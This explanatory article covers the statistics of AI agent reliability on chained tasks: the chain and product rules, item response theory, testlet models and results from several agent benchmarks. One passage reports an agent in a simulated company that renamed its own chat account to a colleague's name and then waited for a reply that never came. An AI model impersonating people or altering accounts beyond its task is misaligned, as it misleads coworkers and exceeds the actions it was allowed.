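# Measuring agent reliability on dependent multi-step task chains

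## Chained tasks and the ways their steps depend on each other

A chained task consists of ordered steps in which later steps use the results of earlier ones, or come up only if the earlier ones succeed. Companies and research groups use such tasks to test what AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools as well as answering questions, can do and how reliable they are. The scores are harder to interpret than marks on an ordinary test because an agent that goes wrong early may fail every later step, so the step results are not independent evidence. Educational testers have studied a similar problem for some forty years, in exams where several questions are based on one reading passage, and much of their mathematics also applies to chained tasks.

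Take an agent that books a business trip through several web services. It has to:

1. sign in to the company's travel account,
2. book flights that fit around a meeting,
3. book a hotel for the nights between the flights,
4. file an itinerary with both confirmation numbers.

The hotel dates depend on the flights, the itinerary needs numbers from both bookings, and every step requires the sign-in. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also uses booking an itinerary as an example. It defines a task as a desired end state plus a criterion for checking that the agent has reached it.

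A *step* is one part of the task that a grader can check separately, and a *run* is one complete attempt at the whole task. The *agent* is the language model together with the software that lets it act, such as the loop that passes the model's requests to tools and the rules for retrying. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent" in this broad sense, while Chen and colleagues use it only for the model and its prompting and call the rest the harness. According to the guide, a grader should check the outcome, such as whether a flight reservation exists in the database, rather than the agent's report that it booked the flight.

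### The chain rule and the product rule

Suppose that a run succeeds only if every step passes. The chain rule of probability then gives the success rate:

P(all steps pass) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor after the first is a step's pass rate among the runs that passed every earlier step. Suppose the agent signs in with probability 0.95, books the right flights in 80% of the runs where it signed in, books the right hotel in 90% of the runs that are correct up to there, and files the itinerary in 95% of the runs that remain. The whole trip succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.65. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying these conditional pass rates is exact however the steps depend on each other.

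The product rule looks almost the same:

P(all steps pass) ≈ P(step 1) × P(step 2) × P(step 3) × …

The product rule replaces each step's conditional pass rate with its unconditional one, the rate at which the step passes regardless of what happened before. If the steps are independent, the two rates are equal and the substitution doesn't change the result. Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show what happens when the steps are dependent. If two steps both pass on heads and both fail on tails, each passes half the time, so the rule predicts that both will pass 1/4 of the time. The true rate is 1/2. If step 1 instead passes only on heads and step 2 only on tails, the prediction is still 1/4, but the true rate is 0.

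The unconditional rates often come from testing each step alone as a short task. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compared the product of such rates with the measured success rate on web-service tasks of up to 20 steps. At 20 steps, the product was 33 percentage points too low. A step may also fail at a different rate on its own than late in a chain. In an experiment in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a model repeated steps 25 to 48 of a long task as a separate task. Failure rates fell to between 0.014 and 0.046, the level of the first 24 steps in a task of that length. The drop may be due to the shorter list or to the absence of the model's own reasoning about the earlier steps, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

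Both formulas assume that a run fails if any step fails, but real agents retry. If the agent books the wrong flight, cancels it and books the right one, a grader has to decide whether step 2 failed. Lin and colleagues exclude such recoveries from their results on the product rule. They describe an alternative convention that counts a step as passed exactly when the run can still end in success, so by definition the run succeeds if and only if all steps pass. However, nobody can observe this label during the run, because it depends on whether some successful continuation exists.

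### Where the dependence comes from

Steps can pass or fail together because they share a cause. Suppose that in half of its runs the agent works out early how the travel site handles dates. In those runs it passes the flight step and the hotel step with probability 0.9 each, and in the other runs with probability 0.3 each. Neither step affects the other. Over all runs the probabilities are:

| | Hotel passes | Hotel fails | Total |
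|---|---|---|---|
| Flight passes | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Flight fails | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The product rule gives a probability of 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 that the agent books both the flight and the hotel correctly, but the true figure is 0.45. The hotel success rate among runs with a correct flight is therefore 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, compared with 0.60 across all runs. The flight booking does not help the hotel booking, but a correct flight booking is a sign that the agent has understood the site.

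In order dependence, by contrast, the earlier result does change the later step. An agent that books a flight for the wrong day carries the wrong dates to the hotel site, and passes there only if it notices. The natural table for this case starts from the flight result:

| Flight step | Probability | Hotel pass rate after it | With hotel pass | With hotel failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
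| Fails | 0.40 | 0.375 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The last two columns are identical to the shared-cause table, so the two explanations cannot be distinguished from these results alone, however many runs are recorded. They can be distinguished by an experiment in which the tester puts a correct flight booking in place beforehand. The hotel success rate then rises to 0.75 under order dependence but stays at 0.60 under a shared cause. The difficulty extends beyond this example. *On the Modeling of Local Dependence* (Noventa, Spoto and colleagues, 2026), a review of the testing literature, cites a proof that models with several abilities are empirically indistinguishable from models with one ability and dependent items.

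A single run can still clearly show order dependence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a repository was, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of several multi-agent systems, and placed the original fault at a median of 18% of the way through the run. Because the sample includes only failures, these figures describe how errors spread through a run but cannot be used to calculate the conditional rates in the chain rule.

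A failure can also leave later steps unattempted. If the travel site shows no hotels until a traveller has a valid flight, the table has cells that are empty by design:

| | Hotel passes | Hotel fails | Hotel not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight passes | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Flight fails | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The hotel step's success rate here depends on how the grader counts unattempted steps. A grader who counts them as failures gets 0.45, and multiplying that by the flight rate gives 0.27, which counts each lost flight twice. A grader who leaves them out gets 0.75, the conditional rate given a booked flight, and 0.60 × 0.75 gives the correct 0.45 for the whole chain. But 0.75 describes only the runs in which the agent booked a flight. If those were also the runs in which it understood the site, it would do worse on hotels in the other runs, where it made no hotel attempts to measure.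 Noventa and colleagues discuss the same pattern in school tests, where mastery of one item is a prerequisite for another. A pupil who can add 1/2 and 1/3 can also add 2 and 3, but the reverse may not be true.

### Ability, difficulty and local independence

Educational testers define dependence against a background model, item response theory. An *item* is a question with a scoring rule, in the definition of Wainer, Bradlow and Wang, in *Testlet Response Theory and Its Applications*, so a step with a grader qualifies. The theory assigns each test taker a number θ for ability and each item a difficulty b on the same scale. The two-parameter logistic model turns them into a probability:

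P(pass | θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of passing is one half. The second item parameter, the discrimination a, sets how steeply the probability rises with ability around that point. For an agent of ability 1 and a hotel step with difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2, a(θ − b) is 1 and the probability of passing is 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73. An agent of ability 0 passes the same step with probability 0.27. Larger versions of the model add parameters for lucky guesses and careless slips.

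To get from single items to a whole test, the model needs a further assumption, local independence. Given ability and the item parameters, the probability of any pattern of results x₁, …, xₙ is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) = P(x₁ | θ) × … × P(xₙ | θ)

NCES, the US education statistics agency, describes local independence in its national school assessment as the assumption that a person's responses depend only on that person's underlying knowledge in the area. Under this assumption, the probability that an agent of fixed ability passes every step is the product of its probabilities of passing each step. Anyone who multiplies one agent's step rates is therefore assuming local independence for that agent.

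Under local independence, results on different items can still be correlated in a group of mixed ability. Noventa and colleagues work through an example with two items of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and test takers whose abilities follow a standard normal distribution. Half pass each item, and 29.3% pass both, compared with 25% if the results were independent in the whole group. The excess arises because more able people tend to pass both items, and it disappears among people of equal ability.

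The trip agent's steps remain dependent even after accounting for general ability. Knowing how one travel site handles dates is separate from that ability and affects every step on the site; testers call a group of items with such a common feature a testlet. A wrong flight date also harms the hotel step, whatever the agent's ability. Testing researchers call the first kind of violation trait dependence and the second response dependence, though Noventa and colleagues complain that authors often blur them. Either one biases the estimates of ability and of item parameters. Dependent items typically look more discriminating than they are because, under the model, their agreement counts as evidence that both measure ability sharply.

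### Steps of one run and repeated runs of one task

Evaluators usually run an agent several times on each task, which creates a separate kind of dependence. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes two-stage sampling, in which the evaluator draws a task and then draws runs of that task. Because tasks vary in difficulty, runs of the same task tend to have similar results even if each run starts afresh.

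Dependence between steps can exist without dependence between runs, and the reverse. In the shared-cause example, the agent understood the travel site in half of its runs. Suppose first that this is a matter of luck in each run. Then the two steps of a run are dependent, and two runs on the same site are independent. Now suppose instead that the agent always understands half of all travel sites and never understands the others. On any given site its steps are independent, and its runs are independent too, but pooled over sites both go together. For the two-step task of booking flight and hotel, the results are:

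| What understanding varies with | One run succeeds | Both of two runs on one site succeed | At least one of two succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| The site | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

The two agents look identical with one run per site. The last two columns are examples of pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed, and pass@k, the probability that at least one does. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which has a 0.75³ ≈ 42% chance of succeeding three runs in a row. This calculation is right for a single task with a 75% success rate. If 75% is the average of one task the agent always completes and another it completes half the time, the average pass^3 is (1 + 0.125)/2, or about 56%.

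### Two meanings of reliability

Engineers and educational testers mean different things by reliability. *Operational reliability* is how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows its approach from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. One of its twelve measures, outcome consistency, is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's pass rate on a task. A task contributes 0 if the agent passes half its runs, and 1 if it passes all or none. The measure excludes capability by design, so an agent that fails to book a trip on every run counts as perfectly consistent, and the result needs to be reported with a success rate.

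*Score reliability* is a property of a set of scores. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines it as the extent to which scores stay consistent across occasions, editions of a test or raters. The usual coefficient is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between test takers. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) applies it to agent configurations on a single task, with scores averaged over n runs:

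score reliability = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within)/n)

The term σ²(between) is the variance of the true success rates, and σ²(within) is the variance from run to run. Take three agents that pass a task in 20%, 50% and 80% of runs. The between variance is 0.06 and the average within variance is 0.19, so single-run scores have a reliability of 0.06/(0.06 + 0.19) = 0.24. Averages over 100 runs have a reliability of 0.97, though the middle agent still fails half the time. Three agents that each pass 99% of runs are dependable, but their scores have a reliability of zero because their true success rates do not differ.

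*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes the same distinction between how one fixed agent behaves and whether a ranking of agents would hold up on new tasks or software. Readers cannot tell from the formula alone which of these a figure measures. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), the "between" variance is the variance between tasks for one agent, so a high figure there means that the tasks differ a lot in difficulty compared with how much the agent's results vary across attempts at the same task.

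Every such coefficient also depends on what counts as repeating the measurement. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define a test taker's true score as the average over repetitions. They hold that no single definition of a repetition is correct, so the investigator has to choose which conditions vary. For the trip agent, a repetition could be the same trip again or a new trip on an unfamiliar site. Scores that hardly change when the agent rebooks the same trip may change a great deal on the new site, where one misunderstanding about dates can make the flight, the hotel and the itinerary all wrong.

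## Multiplying step success rates

If every step has the same success rate p, the product rule gives a chain of n steps a success rate of pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find how many steps a model can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting pⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so the horizon length is

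H = ln(s) / ln(p)

rounded up to a whole number of steps.

| Success rate per step | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 80% | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 | 5 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 23 | 82% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 224 | 98% |

The horizon length is the first step at which the success rate falls below s. An agent with p = 0.95 completes 13 steps 51% of the time and 14 steps 49% of the time, so its horizon length at s = 0.5 is 14.

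When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is about 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to the step rate but makes the horizon ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short questions can make progress seem to be slowing while the length of task that models can complete grows quickly. The same sensitivity makes the formula hard to use for prediction. If an evaluator estimates p as 0.99, give or take 0.005, the horizon could be between 46 and 139 steps, and even that precision requires about 1,500 trials of the step.

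The formula assumes that the success rate is constant and independent of what happened at earlier steps, and that the model never corrects an error, so one mistake ruins the run. If the agent instead catches and repairs each error with a fixed probability c, a step ends up right with probability p + (1 − p)c, which replaces p in the formula. With p = 0.99 and c = 0.5, this raises the step success rate to 0.995 and the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 139. Good estimates of c are hard to find. Wang and colleagues annotated failed runs and found that an agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of them, and no response removed the error, but that sample excludes every run that self-correction saved.

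### Averaging over unequal tasks

Evaluators usually have a step success rate averaged over many tasks, and raising that average to the power n does not give the average success rate for n-step chains. Suppose an agent's step success rate p is 0.99 on half of its tasks and 0.91 on the other half. The mean is 0.95, so the predicted success rate for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The agent actually completes 20 steps in 82% of runs on the easy tasks and 15% on the hard ones, an average of about 48%. At 100 steps, the prediction is 0.6% but the true average is 18%, because nearly all the successes come from the easy tasks.

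The steps in this example are independent within each task. The gap arises because the curve of pⁿ against p bends upwards, so the easy tasks gain more than the hard ones lose. For moderate differences between tasks,

average of pⁿ ≈ p̄ⁿ × (1 + n(n − 1)σ² / 2p̄²)

where p̄ is the mean step rate and σ² its variance across tasks. Here σ is 0.04, and the formula gives 0.36 × 1.34 ≈ 48%. The correction grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. It is 0.2 percentage points for two steps and 12 points for twenty, so differences between tasks that hardly matter in short tests can dominate the results of long ones.

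The pass rate across pooled runs also rises along the chain, from 95% at step 1 to 97.7% at step 20, counting only the runs that reach each step. It rises because the mix of tasks changes, not because the agent improves. Easy tasks make up 50% of the runs at the start and 83% of those that reach step 20.

Differences between the steps of a single task have a weak effect in the other direction. If every task alternates between steps with success rates of 0.99 and 0.91, twenty-step success is (0.99 × 0.91)¹⁰ ≈ 35%, slightly less than the 36% for twenty steps at the mean rate of 0.95.

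In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly older models on four kinds of task and reported a mean success rate of 0.61 per step. From this, the paper projects 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100 steps. But a success rate of 0.61 at every step would give only about 2% at 8 steps (0.61⁸). The projections are probably averages of pⁿ over very unequal combinations of model and task, some with p close to 1. If so, the mean of 0.61 is a poor guide to any of them. Evaluators can avoid this problem by multiplying the rates within each task before averaging the products.

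### Twenty-step chains in APIFlow-Bench

Wan and colleagues compared the success rate of 20-step chains on APIFlow-Bench with the product of the step success rates, and found that the chains succeeded far more often than the product predicted. The benchmark, from the software company Postman, consists of simulated web services called worlds. Each world has a storyline of up to 20 jobs, and each job begins with a failed request and an error message. In one job, a nightly download of station readings fails because an access token has expired. The agent has to refresh the token, then report the current reading and its reference number.

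A language model generated the jobs in sequence, each starting from the state left by a successful run of the previous one. A job entered the benchmark only if a test model solved it in at least three of ten attempts. Eleven worlds reached the full 20 jobs, and two stopped at 5 and 14. Each of the 226 chain tasks covers the first k jobs of a world. Nearly all of the 241 single-step tasks are also jobs from these worlds, so the same jobs appear both alone and in chains.

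A run must pass two checks. For nearly all tasks, the first searches the agent's workspace for a distinctive value that only the correct request returns, and traces it to the response it came from. The second compares the agent's final answer with the expected one, field by field. An agent fails if it finds the right reading but reports it in a sentence and omits the reference number.

Nineteen models attempted every task five times in June and July 2026. They passed 92.9% of runs on single-step tasks and 74.4% on 20-step chains in nine of the eleven full-length worlds. Wan and colleagues predicted the 20-step rate by multiplying the 20 single-step pass rates for each model in each world, and these products averaged 41.4%. Because they calculated each product separately, lasting differences between models or between worlds cannot explain the gap between the predicted 41.4% and the actual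 74.4%. For two-step chains, the predicted and actual rates agreed to within 0.1 percentage points, although large differences in individual worlds cancelled out.

The comparison leaves out two worlds in which no model passed the 20-step chain. Across the benchmark, every model failed 18 of the 226 chain tasks in every run. Each of these tasks has a stored reference solution that passes, so they are solvable, but the grader checks intermediate steps that the chain's condensed instruction does not mention. Wan and colleagues leave open whether the failures come from this mismatch or from real difficulty. Including the two worlds lowers the success rate on 20-step chains to 60.9%.

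Dropping the two worlds where every model failed inflates the observed rate, but it cannot have created the gap. Even if the models had passed every single-step task in those worlds, the average product over all eleven would be (9 × 41.4% + 2 × 100%)/11 ≈ 52%, still below 60.9%.

#### Selective grading

Wan and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap. The first is that the grader checks only the last job in a chain and any earlier jobs whose results a later job needs. The chains have few such dependencies by design, so an agent can often skip jobs. Successful 20-step runs in the nine worlds used a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per job. The pattern is similar on Postman's *APIFlow-Bench 1.0 Leaderboard*, which has since grown to 24 models, 22 of which average 11 to 24 calls per 20-step run.

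By a rough calculation, selective grading could fully explain the result if only about a third of the steps affected the score. A product of 41.4% over 20 steps corresponds to a success rate of 0.957 per step, and between six and seven independent steps at that rate give 74.4%.

The failures suggest that few of them did. Of the 219 failed runs in the nine worlds, 169 left the web service in the correct state and failed only on the final answer. All but two of those 169 came from two worlds, where the models passed just 4.2% and 17.9% of 20-step runs. The published counts imply a success rate of about 92% in the other seven worlds, almost the same as on single-step tasks. If all 20 jobs were necessary and independent, each would need a success rate of 99.6% to produce that result, so these chains probably test mainly the last job.

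Some of the failures at the end may also be due to strict grading. Wan and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which a language model reviewed 935 of the 20-step runs and judged 198 of them defensible even though the grader had marked them as failures.

#### Correlated competence

The other explanation is that a model that handles a world's early jobs tends to handle the later ones too. The prediction already uses separate rates for each model and world, so this can explain the gap only if runs of the same model in the same world differ, as with the trip agent that understood the travel site in only half of its runs.

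The repeated runs make this unlikely among the stronger models. Over all 467 tasks, the frontier models' pass^5 was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average pass rate, so on most tasks they either pass every time or fail every time. If a model always fails one necessary step, correlation cannot make the chain succeed, because a chain cannot succeed more often than its weakest step. The chain could succeed only if the model found that step easier inside the chain or the grader ignored it.

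Weaker models vary more from run to run, and correlated competence may matter for them. GPT-5.4-mini passed 68.5% of runs on average, but it passed only 42.2% of tasks in all five runs. If runs were independent and every task had the same success rate, that second figure would be 0.685⁵ ≈ 15%. The excess is the same averaging effect as before, with repeated runs in place of steps.

These figures also show how much a ranking depends on whether retries count. The 19 models' pass@5 ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%, while their pass^5 ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. Wan and colleagues argue that pass^5 matters more for agents connected to live services, where a failed attempt may already have changed something.

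#### Eleven worlds

The evidence on 20-step chains comes from few independent cases. Wan and colleagues calculated 90% intervals by repeatedly drawing eleven worlds at random with replacement, keeping all five runs of a world together. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 72.7% (45.5% to 90.9%), and the lowest scorer, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 43.6% (23.6% to 63.6%). All 19 intervals overlap. Treating a model's 55 runs as independent would have made the intervals about half as wide. The 33-point gap itself is based on nine worlds, two of which account for most of the failures.

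APIFlow-Bench shows that the product of single-step rates can badly underestimate a chain's score. It offers much weaker evidence about how errors build up when every step is necessary. A test of this would have to name all 20 jobs in the instruction, make each depend on the one before, and check every result.

### Tasks in which every step counts

Sinha and colleagues built a task closer to this design. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no plan because it receives the words in order, and it needs no outside knowledge because the dictionary is in the prompt. The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and did not let them write out any reasoning.

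Five of the seven models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. At a constant success rate of 0.99 per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. The models were also nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers when the researchers tested these operations separately, so multiplying those rates would have given a prediction that was much too high. The separate tests did not require the models to keep an updated total while looking up the next number.

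#### Injected errors

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. The growing length of the conversation or the model's own mistakes in it could be responsible. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

With an error-free history, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, although larger models did better. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. When the history contained more errors, even these large models became less accurate. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its history contains its own earlier ones. They suspect that it comes from training models to predict the most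 likely continuation of a text, since a series of mistakes is likely to be followed by another.

When every step has to be right, self-conditioning cannot explain why a run fails, because it starts only after the first error, when the run has already failed. Suppose the first step of a two-step chain passes 90% of the time, and the second passes 90% of the time after a success but only 50% after a failure. Both pass in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of runs. The second step's overall pass rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%, so multiplying the two overall rates gives 0.9 × 0.86 ≈ 77%, which is too low. A decline in step accuracy makes error-free runs rarer only if it remains when the history contains no errors. Self-conditioning matters more when the agent can still recover or when graders award partial credit.

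*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) fits pⁿ to sequential reasoning tasks and argues instead that the formula tends to overestimate sustained accuracy, because one error corrupts the context for all later steps. But it defines p as the success rate given that the model's state is still correct, so nothing that happens after the first error can affect the probability of an error-free run. The formula would overestimate this probability if accuracy also fell in runs that were still correct.

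Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, model a decline of that kind. They let the error rate after a correct history grow in a straight line, from a base rate ε₀ by an amount g per step. Adding up the error rates over m steps gives an upper limit on the probability of an error-free run:

P(no error in m steps) ≤ exp(−mε₀ − g × m(m + 1)/2)

The g term grows with the square of the length. With the paper's illustrative value of g = 0.001, it reduces the limit by 5% at 10 steps, 37% at 30 and 72% at 50. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4o, an older model, solved 78% of permutation puzzles that needed 10 operations and 34% of those that needed 30. A constant per-step success rate fitted to the 10-operation result predicts 0.78³ ≈ 47% at 30 operations. Adding the g term lowers the prediction to 35%. This fit does not prove that accuracy falls during a run, because longer puzzles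 may be harder from the first step, which would need to be tested separately.

#### Thinking models

Sinha and colleagues repeated the injected-error experiment with Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 no longer depended on the errors in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers propose two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get answers right instead of continuing a pattern. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have led the models to work on each turn afresh.

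Other remedies helped less. Asking models without this training to reason step by step did not remove the self-conditioning. Asking models to recheck earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up the context window. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped considerably, but this works because the last total contains everything the next step needs, which is not true of most tasks.

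Thinking also allowed models to take many more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave each model lists of words that stood for numbers and looked for the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while models that had to answer directly managed at most six. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one error per 10,000 words. A list of numbers can in principle be added in parallel, so this is a weaker test of sequential work than the version with one word per turn.

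To see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic settings, the researchers read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These are subjective judgements about failed runs, and they do not measure how much more often an agent errs after a mistake.

### Newer experiments

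*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested one of the same models, Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, and scored the parts of each step separately. For each of 400 records in a ledger, the model had to add one to a counter, copy a code, add two numbers, and say whether the record had appeared before. It never got the counter wrong in 20 runs. Its error rate in recognising repeated records, measured up to the first such error in each run, rose from 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards.

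Part of this rise comes from the task's design. Repeats from 150 or 300 records earlier could occur only late in the ledger, and the model missed many of them. It did not get worse at spotting repeats from 5 or 40 records earlier, but it began to report new records as repeats, which it had rarely done in the first half.

In another experiment, Serval added 10 to the counter at one point in the history. The model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message included a reminder of the correct value, the model returned to the right count within two steps, again in all 20 runs. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, the steps after the altered one would be correct because each adds one to the previous value, but the final count would still be wrong. A single corrupted value can therefore make a chain's final result wrong without making any later step more error-prone.

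*Debugging code world models* (2026) describes the same pattern in models that simulate program execution. One wrong command made every later state wrong, but when the researchers supplied the correct commands, the models tracked the state for hundreds of steps. Inherited errors are also common in longer analytical work. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis over many turns, errors specific to long interactions made up from 52% of failures (GPT-5.4) to 69% (Kimi K2.6). The largest group of these errors came from turns that were correct in themselves but used an earlier wrong result. The failure rate across such turns counts one original mistake several times, so multiplying turn success rates underestimates the chance of completing the whole chain.

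Models can complete long chains of exact steps under the right conditions. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit code. The model had to make 196 tool calls in order and carry four numbers from one call to the next. With one hosting provider, 34 of 105 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those answers were correct. The other 71 runs stopped early, went into loops or were abandoned during development.

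Pai and Xian contrast the 62% success rate among finished runs with the 14% that an assumed step success rate of 0.99 would give. The result is still compatible with the product rule, because a constant step rate of 0.9975 would give 62%, and one of about 0.992 would give the 20% success rate over all 105 runs. The pattern of errors fits the rule less well, since seven of the failed runs skipped exactly the same eight rounds of the procedure. This suggests that the risk of failure was concentrated at particular points.

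The model succeeded only when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. Without that reasoning, runs usually failed within the first 24 calls. Qwen3's thinking mode had performed well on the running-sum task even though the software deleted its earlier reasoning, so a finding about thinking models in one setting may not apply in another.

Some chains fail much faster than a constant step success rate predicts. In one of Mittal's tasks, an agent follows a series of hidden links and learns the next destination only by inspecting the current one. If the step rate were constant, doubling the number of links would square the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 links, which predicts 76% with 16, but it succeeded in only 13%. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 67% with 8 links, which predicts 45% with 16, but it reached only 27%. The same paper finds that a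 curve of the form pⁿ fits 28 of 36 combinations of model and task better than a threshold or a straight line. Fitting better than two alternatives doesn't show that the step rate is constant, and step accuracy in the longer runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, counting steps after a first error.

Comparisons between tasks of different lengths also involve differences in the kind of work. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average share of a task that the models completed fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The short software tasks include fixing a single function, while the longest include converting a body of code from Python 2 to Python 3.

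Length still affects recent models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asks models to write code for simulated three-dimensional worlds in which one event has to cause the next. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the latter working through the Claude Code software, scored about a fifth of what they did on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked through OpenAI's Codex software, so the surrounding software can change how quickly performance falls. Without success rates for the separate stages, these declines cannot show whether overall success matches the product of those rates.

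### When the product is too low or too high

Dividing the chain rule by the product rule shows what determines the direction of the error. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the rates that the evaluator multiplies, then

true success / predicted success = P(step 1)/p₁ × P(step 2 | step 1)/p₂ × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2)/p₃ × …

The prediction is too low when steps pass more often after an error-free start than in the data used to estimate the rates, and too high when they pass less often. Rates from complete runs include steps that followed an error, so self-conditioning and inherited mistakes make the product too low. Averaging over easy and hard tasks also makes it too low. Rates from short separate tests tend to make the product too high if the agent becomes less accurate as the run gets longer, or if the tests do not require it to carry results forward. If the grader ignores some steps, as in APIFlow-Bench,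 the product is too low because it includes factors that do not affect the score. Multiplying the pass rates of successive milestones, each measured among the runs that reached it, avoids substituting rates measured under other conditions.

Several of these errors can occur together and cancel. Suppose the earlier agent, with half its tasks at 0.99 and half at 0.91, also has a per-step success rate that falls by 0.15 percentage points with every step. Its average success over 20 steps is then about 36%, which matches the prediction of 0.95²⁰ even though the tasks are unequal and the step rate is not constant. An evaluator who checked only 20-step chains would conclude that the product rule works. At 100 steps, however, the rule predicts 0.6% success, while the agent would succeed less than 0.1% of the time.

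## Testlet models: allowing for difficulty that steps share

Reading tests usually ask several questions about each passage, because a passage takes too long to read for just one question. But a pupil who misreads the passage will do worse on all its questions than general reading ability would predict, and one who already knows the subject will do better. The questions also overlap, and Wainer, Bradlow and Wang (2007) point out in *What's a Testlet and Why Do We Need Them?* that each further question about a 250-word passage adds less new information about the reader.

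In the 1980s, this dependence became a practical problem for computerised adaptive tests, which choose each question based on earlier answers, using a statistical model that assumes local independence. The developers of the US military's adaptive aptitude test avoided dependent items by replacing passages of about 300 words and five questions with passages of about 120 words and one question. Scores on the new section correlated only 0.38 with scores on the old one, compared with a median of 0.72 for the other sections. Wainer and colleagues conclude that the shorter passages changed what the section measured. Evaluators who replace a long task with separate short tests of its steps also risk changing what they measure.

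In 1987, Wainer and Kiely proposed a different solution. They kept the questions together and treated the group, which they called a testlet, as the unit of the test. *The origins of testlet response theory* (Wainer, Bradlow and Wang, 2010) quotes their definition, which covers items on one content area that test writers develop as a unit, with a fixed number of paths through them.

### The model

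Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1999), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, added one term to a standard item response model. In its logistic form, the extended model is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b − γ)

P is the probability that a given test taker passes a given item. As in the two-parameter model, θ is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The new term, γ, is the testlet effect. Each test taker has a separate value of γ for each testlet, and it applies to all the items in that testlet. Because the model subtracts γ, a positive value makes the testlet harder for that person and a negative value makes it easier. If γ is zero, the equation is the ordinary two-parameter model.

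*Markov Network for Modeling Local Item Dependence in Cognitively Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) describes the testlet effect as an interaction between a person and a cluster of items. The effect does not measure how hard a passage is for everyone, because the item difficulties already include that.

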